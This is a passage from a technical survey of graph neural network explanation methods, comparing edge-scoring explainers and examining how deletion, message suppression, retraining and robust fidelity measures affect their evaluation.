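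Wang and colleagues also observe that RC-Explainer picks edges more or less at random once it has found the most influential ones. A low rank is therefore weak evidence that an edge is irrelevant, since the edge may duplicate a higher-ranked one.

In the newer *CastX*, Yu, Chen and colleagues also train a network by reinforcement learning, but to delete edges from the full graph. Their method credits each deletion with later rewards as well as its own, which addresses the problem of the first pick. It also averages each edge's effect over copies of the graph in which random edges are missing or added, which helps with redundancy. If b is missing from two of ten copies, removing a raises the loss by 2.25 in those two, so a's average effect is 0.45 instead of 0.

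CastX then tests whether each edge's average effect is statistically significant, which can undo the benefit. The test pools the ten values from before the removal with the ten from after it, shuffles them into two equal groups, and counts how often the groups' averages differ by at least as much as the original groups' averages did. Here, this happens whenever the two low values land in the same group, so the p-value is 9/19, or about 0.47. CastX deletes any edge with a p-value of 0.1 or more, so it would delete a and could delete b too.

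CastX still had the highest accuracy averaged over explanation sizes on the three datasets in the table above. On Mutagenicity it scored 0.95, compared with 0.91 for RC-Explainer and 0.87 for Gem. The gap to Gem was wider on REDDIT-MULTI-5K (0.55 against 0.40) and Visual Genome (0.92 against 0.73). A version of CastX that measured effects only on the original graph scored two or three points lower, so averaging the effects made only a modest difference.

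### Searching for whole subgraphs

Yuan and colleagues' SubgraphX scores connected subgraphs instead of single edges. It treats a candidate subgraph as one player and every other node within $L$ hops as a separate player, then estimates the subgraph's Shapley value from the predicted probability. For simplicity, suppose the players are bonds. A subgraph that contains both a and b then scores 0.85, the full difference between 0.95 and 0.10, whether the bonds are redundant or the network needs both. A subgraph with only one of them scores about 0.43. This difference in scores favors including both bonds, whereas distillation drops one of a redundant pair.

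Monte Carlo tree search generates the candidates. It starts from the whole graph and removes one node at a time until the subgraph is small enough. It repeats this 20 times, favouring removals that led to high scores earlier or that it has rarely tried, and returns the best subgraph it found. Each score is an average over 100 random sets of the other players. Yuan and colleagues set the features of absent nodes to zero but keep their edges, because they consider graphs very sensitive to structural changes.

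On 50 molecules with an average of 25 atoms, SubgraphX took 77.8 seconds per molecule, GNNExplainer 16.2 seconds, and PGExplainer 0.02 seconds after 362 seconds of training. The deletion fidelity was 0.55 for SubgraphX, 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer. SubgraphX's score was about three times the others, although the SubgraphX paper describes it as "300% higher". When the players in the Shapley calculation were not limited to nodes within $L$ hops, the search took 865 seconds and had a deletion fidelity of 0.53. Calculating the Shapley values exactly took more than ten hours.

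Requiring the subgraph to be connected can still hide redundancy. If a molecule has interchangeable nitro groups at opposite ends, a small connected subgraph cannot include both, because it would also have to include the atoms between them.

GISExplainer, from Xian and colleagues, uses the interactions themselves to choose edges. It starts at the node whose label needs explaining and repeatedly adds a neighbouring edge, choosing the one that most increases the subgraph's importance,

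$$T(S) = \sum_{A \subseteq S,\ |A| > 1} |B(A)|$$

where $A$ is a group of edges within the subgraph. The absolute values mean that redundant edges and edges that the network needs together both count as important. However, they also discard the sign, which is what distinguishes the two cases. Independent edges cause a further problem. Their interaction is zero, so they add nothing to $T$ even if each has a large effect on the prediction.

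In tests on 20 nodes per dataset with a two-layer GCN, GISExplainer did well on deletion fidelity while keeping few edges:

| Dataset | Explainer | Deletion fidelity | Share of edges in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | GISExplainer | 84.8 | 14% |
| BA-Shapes | Gem | 82.7 | 48% |
| BA-Shapes | SubgraphX | 64.0 | 58% |
| Cora | GISExplainer | 18.2 | 15% |
| Cora | Gem | 10.8 | 38% |
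| Cora | SubgraphX | 9.2 | 9% |

Gem did better than SubgraphX on BA-Shapes, even though SubgraphX's explanations removed more of the graph. Considering combinations of edges therefore doesn't guarantee a better explanation, although 20 nodes are too few to rank the methods conclusively.

GISExplainer is also slow, because the number of groups can double with each edge that joins the explanation. In a timing test on five nodes per dataset, it took an average of 502 seconds on BA-Shapes and 6,420 seconds, almost two hours, on the citation network PubMed. Xian and colleagues had already cut the BA-Shapes time from 4,349 seconds by restricting the calculation to connected groups.

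### AND, OR and ADDER gates

The same patterns occur in transformers, the networks behind most language models. Researchers can describe a transformer as a graph whose nodes are its components, such as attention heads, and whose edges each carry one component's output to another. They look for a circuit, a small set of edges that performs a particular task. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that the edges found this way depend on the direction of the test.

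Each test uses a normal input and a corrupted one, for instance with a name changed. Noising runs the transformer on the normal input but replaces the value one edge carries with its value from the corrupted run, which resembles removing one edge from an intact graph. Denoising runs the transformer on the corrupted input but restores one edge's normal value, which resembles adding one edge to an emptied graph.

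Chen and colleagues use three kinds of logic gate to describe how edges combine at a component. Redundant edges form an OR gate, edges that are needed together form an AND gate, and edges with independent effects form an ADDER gate. Noising finds the complete AND and ADDER gates, while denoising finds the complete OR and ADDER gates. The loss increases in the earlier table follow the same pattern. They are zero for redundant bonds when one is removed and for jointly needed bonds when one is restored.

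One test of how such methods handle duplicate edges used a toy transformer with two attention heads, each with an output of 1. The sum $x$ of the two outputs passes through the function $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which acts as an OR gate because it equals 1 if at least one head is active. Under noising, EAP found neither edge of the OR gate. EAP uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect with all the others in place. ACDC, which goes through the edges in sequence and deletes those whose effect is below a threshold, found one of the two, and the search order determined which. Gem's loss increases and its distillation fail in the same two ways.

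The gates also explain why the two usual measures of an explanation can lead to different choices of edges. The smallest explanation with the best sufficiency includes every edge from each AND gate but only one from each OR gate. The smallest explanation with the best deletion fidelity includes every edge from each OR gate, since any edge left in the graph would preserve the output, but only one from each AND gate.

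To find all the gates, Chen and colleagues run both the noising and denoising tests and select the same number of edges with each. Edges selected only by noising belong to AND gates, those selected only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those selected by both belong to ADDER gates. If the two sets differ greatly in size, the method mislabels many ADDER edges.

Chen and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the task of naming the person who receives a drink in a sentence about two people. The edges entering an OR gate came almost entirely from components with the same function, which suggests that these components back each other up. The edges entering an AND gate usually came from components with different functions. Removing a circuit found with both tests damaged the model's performance more than removing one of the same size found by noising alone. However,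 the two kinds of circuit reproduced the original output about equally well on their own, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show theirs are better.

Testing in both directions would take little compute for a small graph. A molecule with 31 bonds would need 64 runs of the target network: one on the intact molecule, 31 with one bond removed, one with no bonds, and 31 with a single bond restored. But a molecule with only one bond resembles the training data far less than a molecule missing one bond does.

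Both tests together can still miss edges when gates feed into one another. Suppose a network predicts "mutagenic" only if bond c is present along with at least one of a and b. Removing a from the intact molecule changes nothing because b can replace it, and restoring a to the emptied molecule changes nothing because c is missing. The same is true of b. If the whole group is worth 2.25, the Shapley values are 1.50 for c and 0.38 each for a and b. Bond a gets credit because the average also includes the order c, a, b, in which restoring a changes the prediction, and b gets credit from the order c, b, a.

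## Two ways of removing an edge from a graph neural network

Gem's loss increases, its distillation and the usual tests of deletion fidelity all involve removing edges and rerunning the target network, and a program can remove an edge in two ways. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph, so the network recomputes everything that depends on the set of edges, such as node degrees and attention weights. Message suppression leaves the edge in place but sets the message sent along it to zero, so the other messages keep their weights. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, showed that the choice of method can change which of two explanations looks better.

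### What happens to the other messages

In a simple example, a node has three neighbours, a, b and c, and the layer weights each incoming message by one over the number of neighbours. Removing the edges from a and b leaves only c's message. Structural deletion reduces the number of neighbours to one, so c's message gets a weight of 1, whereas message suppression keeps the number at three and the weight at 1/3.

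This difference can reverse the sign of a loss increase. Suppose the messages are single numbers, 6 from a, 1 from b and −1 from c, and their weighted sum is the log odds of the correct class. On the intact graph the sum is 2, which gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.127. Removing one edge at a time gives:

| Edge removed | Log odds after deletion | Loss increase from deletion | Log odds after suppression | Loss increase from suppression |
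|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00 | 0.566 | 0.00 | 0.566 |
| b | 2.50 | −0.048 | 1.67 | 0.046 |
| c | 3.50 | −0.097 | 2.33 | −0.034 |

Edge b carries weak evidence for the correct class, so suppressing its message raises the loss. Deleting b lowers the loss because b no longer reduces the weight of the much stronger message from a. Both results are correct, because suppression measures only what b's message contributes, while deletion also measures how b's presence changes the weights of the other messages.

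The appropriate way to remove an edge depends on the question. A chemist who wants to know what the network would predict for a molecule without a certain bond needs structural deletion. A developer who wants to know which messages the network uses may prefer suppression. Like deletion, suppression can take the network outside its training data, by producing internal values that no real graph would.

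### When the two removals agree

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two removals give identical outputs if three conditions hold. In every layer, adding a message of zero must not change the aggregate, and the weight on a message must not depend on which other edges exist. The final readout must depend only on the nodes' final vectors.

The proof is by induction on the layers. Both runs start with the same node features. If the node vectors agree after some layer, the messages on the remaining edges agree too. Structural deletion aggregates those messages with recomputed weights, which equal the original weights because they don't depend on the deleted edges. Suppression aggregates the same weighted messages plus zeros, which don't change the result. The node vectors therefore agree after the next layer as well, so the outputs agree.

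A GIN meets both conditions because it sums neighbours' vectors without weighting them. A GCN doesn't meet the condition on weights because it normalises by degree. GATv2, a revised graph attention network, doesn't meet it either, because the attention weights at each node must sum to one. If three neighbours have equal attention weights of 1/3, deleting the edge from one raises the other two weights to 1/2, whereas suppressing its message leaves them at 1/3.

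A plain mean breaks the condition on zeros, since the mean of 4 and 2 is 3 but the mean of 4, 2 and 0 is 2. A mean written as a sum with weights of one over the number of neighbours, as in the three-neighbour example, breaks the condition on weights instead. A maximum can also break the condition on zeros, because an added zero becomes the largest value if all the messages are negative.

To check the theory, Di Mauro and colleagues tried both ways of removing every possible set of edges from a small irregular graph and recorded the largest difference between the two in any logit. The table also includes GraphSAGE, another common design, which can use either a sum or a mean.

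| Layer | Zeros change nothing | Weights ignore other edges | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | yes | yes | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE with a sum | yes | yes | 0.000 |
| GCN | yes | no | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | yes | no | 0.715 |
| GraphSAGE with a mean | no | yes | 0.410 |

These networks were untrained, so the figures show that the two removals can differ, but not how much they usually differ in practice. The conditions are sufficient for the removals to agree, but not necessary. For example, taking the mean after multiplying each message by the current number of neighbours violates both conditions, but the result is always a plain sum, so the removals still agree.

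For layers that add up weighted messages, the difference at a node $v$ after the first layer has a simple formula:

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{u \in R} \left(c'_{uv} - c_{uv}\right) m_{uv}$$

Here $R$ is the set of neighbours whose edges remain, $m_{uv}$ is the message from $u$, and $c_{uv}$ and $c'_{uv}$ are its weights before and after the deletion. The removed messages don't appear in the formula because they contribute nothing under either method of removal. Large changes in the weights can still produce a small difference. For example, if the weights of messages 1 and −1 rise by the same amount, their contributions to the difference cancel.

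The condition on the readout matters if a program also drops nodes that have lost all their edges. The dropped nodes no longer contribute to the pooled vector, so even a GIN can give different outputs. In *GInX-Eval* (2023), strict removal, which removes nodes as well as edges, lowered accuracy by on the order of 0.1, compared with 0.01 for a softer form of removal.

### Testing each ranking with both removals

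Anyone who builds an explainer that perturbs the graph has to choose a kind of removal, and so does anyone who tests its explanations. Di Mauro and colleagues varied the two choices separately. They scored edges with integrated gradients, a method that multiplies each edge by a gate, raises the gates from 0 to 1, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each gate along the way. Placing the gates before the network calculates degrees or attention gives a "deletion ranking" of the edges, and placing them on the finished messages gives a "suppression ranking".

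They then tested each ranking with each removal method. In each test, they removed the top 10% of edges, then 20%, and so on up to 50%, and recorded how far the logit of the originally predicted class fell. The score is the area under the curve of these falls, so a higher score means the top-ranked edges had more effect on the output.

The experiment covered 22 combinations of dataset and architecture, using four artificial datasets, five real ones, and GIN, GCN and GATv2 networks. For each combination, Di Mauro and colleagues trained 40 networks with different random seeds, ten at each depth from two to five layers. They explained up to 50 test graphs per network. They excluded the GCN and GATv2 results for Tox21, a toxicity dataset, from the comparison because those networks predicted the same class for almost every molecule. This left nine GIN combinations and 11 GCN or GATv2 combinations.

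The GIN networks served as a control, since the theory predicts no difference between the removals. In all nine combinations, the two tests agreed to within 0.00001 on the logit. The other 11 gave these results:

| Dataset | Network | Deletion ranking's lead when tested by deletion | Suppression ranking's lead when tested by suppression | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |
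| BA-MultiShapes | GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | 3.123 |
| SPMotif | GCN | 0.090 | 0.407 | 0.497 |
| Synth-Dist | GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| MUTAG | GCN | 0.438 | 0.300 | 0.738 |
| Mutagenicity | GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 1.114 |
| BACE | GCN | 0.484 | 0.353 | 0.838 |
| Reddit-Binary | GCN | 0.572 | 0.681 | 1.253 |
| MUTAG | GATv2 | 0.132 | 0.165 | 0.297 |
| Mutagenicity | GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.275 |
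| BACE | GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.533 |

If the kind of test made no difference to the comparison, each sum would be zero. The sum was clearly positive in 10 of the 11 combinations, and it was positive for all ten seeds in each of those. In nine combinations, both leads were positive, so each ranking beat the other on the test that used its own kind of removal. In those nine, an evaluator who ran only one test would have picked a ranking that lost on the other.

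The differences aren't trivial. The curves cover edge removals from 0 to 50%, so an area of 0.5 between two curves corresponds to an average difference of 1 in the logit. On Mutagenicity with a GCN, the deletion ranking leads by an area of 0.892, which is an average difference of about 1.8 in the logit.

Synth-Dist, where the label depends on the distance between two house motifs, is an exception to the pattern of each ranking doing better when the test removes edges the same way. The suppression ranking did better in both tests there, though by much more when the test used suppression. On BA-2Motifs the sum was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and it fell from 0.43 with two layers to −0.92 with four.

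Unsurprisingly, a ranking usually does better on a test that resembles the way it was made. One of CXPlain's reviewers suspected the same kind of advantage in that method's tests on images. This makes comparisons between explainers that use different removals harder to trust, because the choice of test may determine which explainer scores higher. A larger area also shows only that the output is more sensitive to that particular removal of those edges, not that the explanation is better.

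A single logit can mislead, so the results were also checked with log odds and probabilities. With log odds, the sum was clearly positive in nine combinations, and both leads were clearly positive in eight. With probabilities, the counts were ten and nine, the same as with the logit, but the combinations were not exactly the same. On SPMotif, the sum fell from 0.497 with the logit to 0.015 with log odds, which suggests that the removals mostly shifted the logits of all the classes together. The overall finding holds across the three measures, at least for GCNs. The evidence for GATv2 is more limited because it comes from three molecular datasets.

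### One edge or two

Graph software usually stores an undirected edge as two directed edges, one for messages in each direction. The main experiment ranked and removed them separately, so a test could block the message from one atom to another but keep the message in the other direction, which doesn't correspond to removing a chemical bond.

Di Mauro and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with each pair as a single unit, adding the two scores and removing both directions together. All 11 combinations then had a positive sum and two positive leads. The sum for BA-2Motifs changed from −0.263 to 0.332, so its unusual result depended on treating the two directions of an edge separately.

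It also makes sense to test Gem on undirected graphs by whole edges, because its explainer gives both directions of an edge the same score. If a test counts the directions separately, their order is arbitrary, and a cut-off can include one direction of an edge but exclude the other.

### The check with GNNExplainer

The same ambiguity exists in GNNExplainer's fitted masks. Ying and colleagues' formula applies the mask to the adjacency matrix, so a GCN that calculates degrees from the masked matrix would also change the weights on other edges. Di Mauro and colleagues point out that the PyTorch Geometric version multiplies each message by the mask after normalisation. Two users could therefore run GNNExplainer on the same network and fit masks to different computations.

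When Di Mauro and colleagues fitted both kinds of mask and tested each with both removals, each mask did best under its own removal in only four of the 11 combinations. They also scored the PyTorch Geometric version's rankings under both removals. The scores differed by more than chance would explain in seven combinations, with suppression giving the higher score in five and deletion in two. On BA-2Motifs, suppression gave the higher score when the measure was the logit, but deletion did when it was the probability.

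The result for the two kinds of mask is hard to interpret because GNNExplainer was unstable. Each graph got five fits of 100 steps from different starting masks, and the resulting rankings were often only weakly correlated. In a separate trial of up to 1,600 steps, the rankings did not stabilize at any length tested. Differences between the two kinds of mask may therefore partly reflect the starting masks. The comparison of one ranking under two tests is safer because the ranking stays the same.

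SubgraphX has strong results on deletion fidelity, but another comparison mostly favored GNNExplainer. Di Mauro and colleagues matched the number of edges the two methods selected, then deleted those edges structurally. Deleting GNNExplainer's edges changed the predicted class more often in seven of nine combinations, with a difference of 7.2 percentage points on Mutagenicity with a GCN. This test may put SubgraphX at a disadvantage because SubgraphX calculates its scores by setting node features to zero while keeping the edges.

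### Which removal Gem's explainer learns

An explainer trained on loss increases learns to predict the effects of whichever kind of removal produced its targets. In the three-neighbour example, it would learn from deletion that edge b slightly harms the prediction, but from suppression that b slightly helps. More training data wouldn't resolve this difference, because each target is exact for its own kind of removal.

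This small difference can change which subgraph distillation produces. With structural deletion, Gem's procedure would remove c and then b, since each removal lowers the loss, and keep only a. With suppression, it would remove c but restore b, because removing b raises the loss by 0.034, so the distilled subgraph would contain both a and b.

The Gem paper suggests structural deletion but does not confirm it. In its equations, the target network is applied to the computation graph without the edge. The paper's claim that Gem works on any black box also makes sense only with structural deletion. A user can delete an edge before sending a graph to an online model, but suppressing a message requires changing the calculation inside the model.

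However, Lin and colleagues had full access to the three-layer GCNs in their experiments, and the paper doesn't specify whether their program recalculated degrees after each removal. A program that normalises the adjacency matrix once, stores it, and sets individual entries to zero would perform message suppression. If the GCNs added up messages without normalising them, as some networks called GCNs do, the two removals would be the same. It is therefore unclear which removal produced Gem's published targets, and anyone reproducing them should check the code.

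Software settings can change the effect of removing an edge without the user noticing. The GCN layer in PyTorch Geometric normally computes normalisation from the list of edges it receives, so passing it a shorter list performs structural deletion. With caching switched on, the layer reuses the normalised edges from its first run, so the shorter list would have no effect and every loss increase would be zero. A simple check is to delete one edge and see whether the weights on the neighbouring edges change as the formula predicts.

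### GraphMask and learned replacements

Another option is to replace the message with something other than zero. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) do this in GraphMask, an explainer for networks that process language, which they introduced in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*. They argue that a network trained on graphs where every node has many neighbours may become unstable when some nodes have few. An edge can then seem important only because the normalisation depends on it. They also point out that zero may be an unsuitable replacement because it can disturb the normalisation statistics too.

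GraphMask keeps the edge in place and, at layer $k$, replaces the message $m_{uv}^{(k)}$ with

$$\tilde{m}_{uv}^{(k)} = z_{uv}^{(k)}\, m_{uv}^{(k)} + \left(1 - z_{uv}^{(k)}\right) b^{(k)}$$

The gate $z_{uv}^{(k)}$ is 1 to keep the message and 0 to replace it with $b^{(k)}$, a vector that GraphMask learns for the whole layer. Setting $b^{(k)}$ to zero would make this message suppression. If the learned value in the three-neighbour example were 1, replacing b's message would change nothing, and GraphMask could mark the edge as superfluous. A constant can replace the message on a superfluous edge, but the network might still do worse with no message there at all.

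A small network predicts each gate from the edge's message and the vectors of the two nodes it connects. Training minimises the number of open gates while keeping the target's output within a set tolerance of the original. GraphMask is therefore an amortised explainer like Gem, but it learns from gradients through the target network rather than from loss increases, and it needs access to the network's internal vectors. It also has a separate gate for each edge at every layer, whereas Gem gives each edge one score.

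Schlichtkrull and colleagues found an advantage besides speed to training one explainer on many graphs. They built graphs with a central node and 6 to 12 coloured edges, and trained a network to decide whether one named colour had more edges than another. The network has to count every edge of both colours, so a correct explanation includes all of them. In the table, precision is the share of selected edges that are correct, and recall is the share of correct edges that are selected.

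| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the smallest sufficient set | 100.0 | 16.7 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 |
| GraphMask, fitted to each graph | 96.7 | 26.2 |
| GraphMask, trained once | 98.8 | 100.0 |

Methods that search each graph separately can keep a single edge of the more common colour, because that edge is enough to get the same answer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this hindsight bias. The trained version of GraphMask avoids it because its gates depend only on local information and so can't reveal which colour is more common. Gem's explainer also uses local information, but its distillation searches each training graph separately and uses the true label, so the explainer's training targets can have the same bias.

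The bias also appeared in a three-layer network that answers questions by connecting mentions of entities, such as people and places, across documents. The trained version of GraphMask kept 27% of the messages, over half of them in the bottom layer, and lowered accuracy by only 0.4%. The version fitted to each example had 91.0% of its kept messages in the top layer and 0.4% in the bottom layer. But dropping the whole bottom layer lowered accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer, which supports the trained version's finding about where the network used its edges.

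## Testing explanations by deleting parts of the graph

Gem's explainer is trained on how much the target network's loss increases when edges are removed, and researchers usually test its explanations by removing edges and running the same network again. This test is partly circular because, if removing edges gives a distorted picture of what the network relies on, the training targets share that distortion and the test can't reveal it. Comparing predicted and actual loss increases on new graphs is still a fair check of how well the explainer predicts, but it can't show whether loss increases are the right thing to predict.

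The main source of distortion is distribution shift, the difference between the graphs the target network was trained on and the altered graphs it receives after removals. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) lists 19 earlier works on explaining graph neural networks. Sixteen measured sufficiency or necessity (a measure related to deletion fidelity), and 14 of those did not account for distribution shift. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026), which introduces a new way to score nodes, still relies on removals but warns that distribution shift may affect the results.

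### Two reasons for a rise in loss

A nitro group contains a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms. Deleting one of these bonds leaves an oxygen atom attached to nothing, which cannot occur in a molecule. If the loss rises, the network may have relied on the bond as evidence of mutagenicity, or it may be responding unpredictably because nothing in its training determined how it should handle an unattached oxygen atom.

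Suppose the probability of the correct class falls from 0.90 to 0.60, but would have fallen only to 0.88 if the network's training had included broken molecules. The loss increase then has two parts:

$$\ln\frac{0.90}{0.60} = \ln\frac{0.90}{0.88} + \ln\frac{0.88}{0.60}, \qquad 0.405 = 0.022 + 0.383$$

Only the first part reflects evidence that the bond provided, but running the frozen network gives only the total. The total correctly measures how this network responds to this deletion, but not how important the bond is in ordinary molecules.

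*GInX-Eval* shows that the second part can be substantial. One of its experiments used artificial graphs that contain either a grid or a house motif, and removed the edges outside the motif first. The network's accuracy fell even though the edges that determine the class were still there. After further training on graphs with the same edges missing, the network lost no accuracy.

Distribution shift can also make good explanations look bad. In another experiment, the network's internal vectors for valid fragments of a toxic molecule were closer to those of non-toxic molecules. On BA-2Motifs, choosing edges at random got the best sufficiency score of any method.

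### Why keeping K edges is the larger shift

Calculating a loss increase removes one edge, while testing sufficiency removes all but $K$. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, describe how the damage might grow. They assume that if a graph differs by $d$ edges from the nearest typical graph, the network agrees with the best possible classifier with probability

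$$\left(\frac{1}{d+1}\right)^{\delta}$$

where a larger $\delta$ means a less robust network. The table applies this to a molecule with 31 bonds, with $\delta = 0.1$ and every removed bond adding one to $d$.

| Test | Bonds removed | Probability of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Loss increase of one bond | 1 | 0.93 |
| Deletion fidelity of 5 bonds | 5 | 0.84 |
| Sufficiency of 15 bonds | 16 | 0.75 |
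| Sufficiency of 5 bonds | 26 | 0.72 |
| Sufficiency of the 2 bonds in a nitro group | 29 | 0.71 |

Zheng and colleagues assumed the formula because they needed it for a proof, not because they had measured it. The number of removed edges is only a rough guide, because deleting one bond can break a ring, while removing a whole side group may leave a graph close to that of an ordinary smaller molecule.

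In Gem, this shift grows from one stage to the next. Loss increases are measured on nearly intact graphs, the later steps of distillation use much smaller ones, and the accuracy test uses only $K$ edges. Distribution shift may therefore explain some of Gem's poor results with 15 edges on NCI1, but probably not all of them, because the same network did much better on distilled subgraphs of that size. Distillation did, however, have the advantage of using the true labels.

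A single test result can be ambiguous. In an example from Li and colleagues, the target network misclassified a molecule in Mutagenicity. It made the same wrong prediction on the 15-edge explanations from GNNExplainer and GANExplainer but not on Gem's, so Li and colleagues call Gem's explanation incorrect. However, the test doesn't show whether Gem picked the wrong edges, its use of the true label favoured edges that count against the wrong prediction, or the network responded oddly to a fragment of the molecule.

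Deleting parts of a graph also changes how a network processes the remaining edges, because each node receives fewer messages. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that produce an explanation along with each prediction. When such a network received its own explanation as input, it often produced a different one. Scores changed most for unimportant edges and were fairly stable for motif edges.

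### Retraining on the reduced graphs

An early proposal, *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), corrects for the shift statistically, by treating it as a hidden influence on both the explanation and the prediction. *GInX-Eval* instead makes the reduced graphs familiar to the network. It removes the top-ranked fraction $t$ of the explanation's edges from every training and test graph, fine-tunes the network on the reduced training graphs, and measures its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. The score is

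$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(f_t(G_i \setminus S_i^t) = y_i\right)$$

where $f_t$ is the fine-tuned network, $S_i^t$ contains the edges removed from graph $G_i$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. A high score means that the network could not do without those edges even after more training.

A second score measures whether the explainer ranks the edges in the right order:

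$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,0.8} (1-t)\left(\text{GInX}(t+0.1) - \text{GInX}(t)\right)$$

If removing the first 10% of the edges lowers accuracy by 0.30, EdgeRank is 0.30. If the same drop occurs as the share of edges removed rises from 50% to 60%, EdgeRank is 0.15.

Removing random edges reduced the fine-tuned networks' accuracy more than removing the edges that PGExplainer, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients or Occlusion ranked highest. Occlusion scores each part of an input by hiding it, so of these methods it comes closest to measuring the loss increase. However, on every dataset with known motifs except Benzene, removing random edges also reduced accuracy about as much as removing the correct edges, so the test can do little to distinguish good explainers from bad ones on those datasets.

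The main objection to retraining is that it produces a different network from the one being explained. Suppose every toxic molecule contains two bonds that indicate toxicity, a and b, and the original network uses only a. An explainer that ranks a first is correct. But once a is removed from all the training molecules, the network can learn to use b. Its accuracy doesn't fall, so the explainer gets a poor score. *GInX-Eval* acknowledges that when edges are correlated, accuracy may not drop until all of them are removed. On MUTAG, accuracy was still 85% after half the edges were removed at random. Like the auxiliary predictors that preceded CXPlain, the score therefore measures whether the removed edges carried information that the rest of the graph lacks, not how much the original network used them.

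Retraining can also leak the class label. If an explainer removes ring bonds from mutagenic molecules and side-chain bonds from the others, the network can learn to predict the class from which kind of bond is missing. Accuracy then stays high, and the explainer again looks worse than it is. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Comparing 12 explainers at nine levels of removal requires 108 rounds of fine-tuning for each network and dataset, and *GInX-Eval* recommends the procedure for validating other measures, not for routine use.

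### Removing a few edges at random

Robust Fidelity, the measure that Zheng and colleagues propose, leaves the target network alone and makes the removals smaller. Let $E_\alpha(S)$ be a random selection from a set of edges $S$ that includes each edge with probability $\alpha$. The new versions of deletion fidelity and the sufficiency gap are

$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\left[p(y \mid G) - p(y \mid G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S))\right]$$

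$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\left[p(y \mid G) - p(y \mid S \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus S))\right]$$

With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, these are the ordinary measures. Zheng and colleagues used $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, so they removed about a tenth of the explanation for the first measure and about a tenth of the rest of the graph for the second. They averaged each score over 50 random selections.

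To test the measures, they built explanations of known quality by removing some of the planted motif's edges and adding others from outside it. They then calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the explanation's distance from the motif. Worse explanations should have lower deletion fidelity and a larger sufficiency gap, so correct measures of the two would have correlations of −1 and 1, respectively.

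| Network and dataset | Deletion fidelity | Robust version | Sufficiency gap | Robust version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |

The improvement is large for the GCNs on Tree-Cycles and MUTAG, where the ordinary measures were close to useless. On Tree-Grid with a GIN, all the measures ranked the explanations in reverse order. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the GIN generalised poorly there. If so, it may not have relied on the grids, in which case distance from the motif was the wrong standard for judging its explanations.

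Small random removals work less well for small explanations. With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, a five-edge explanation loses no edges in 59% of the selections, and a two-edge explanation loses none in 81%. The score depends mostly on what happens when a single edge is missing, which brings back the problem of redundancy. In the earlier molecules, losing both bonds lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.10. If the network needs both bonds, at least one is missing in 19% of the selections, and the score is 0.16. If either bond is enough, both are missing in only 1%, and the score is 0.0085. The ordinary measure gives 0.85 in both cases. For an explainer trained on single removals, Robust Fidelity therefore reduces the distribution shift but makes the test more circular.

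### Fine-tuning once on random masks

Much of the same group later combined the two ideas. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, point out that a network can be unreliable even after a small removal, and that removing a fixed share of a large explanation still removes a lot. They fine-tune a copy $f'$ of the original network to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(y, f'(x \setminus M))\right]$$

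where $M$ is a random set that contains up to a share $\beta$ of the input's elements. The masks don't depend on any explanation, so they can't reveal the class, and one copy serves for testing every explainer.

The test then removes no more than the copy encountered in training. For an input with $n$ elements and an explanation with $s$, the shares to remove from the explanation and from the rest are

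$$\alpha^+ = \min\left(\alpha^+_{\text{orig}},\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\right), \qquad \alpha^- = \min\left(\alpha^-_{\text{orig}},\ \frac{\beta n}{n-s}\right)$$

For a molecule with 31 bonds and $\beta = 0.1$, at most three bonds can be removed. Without this limit, removing half of a 15-bond explanation would take out seven.

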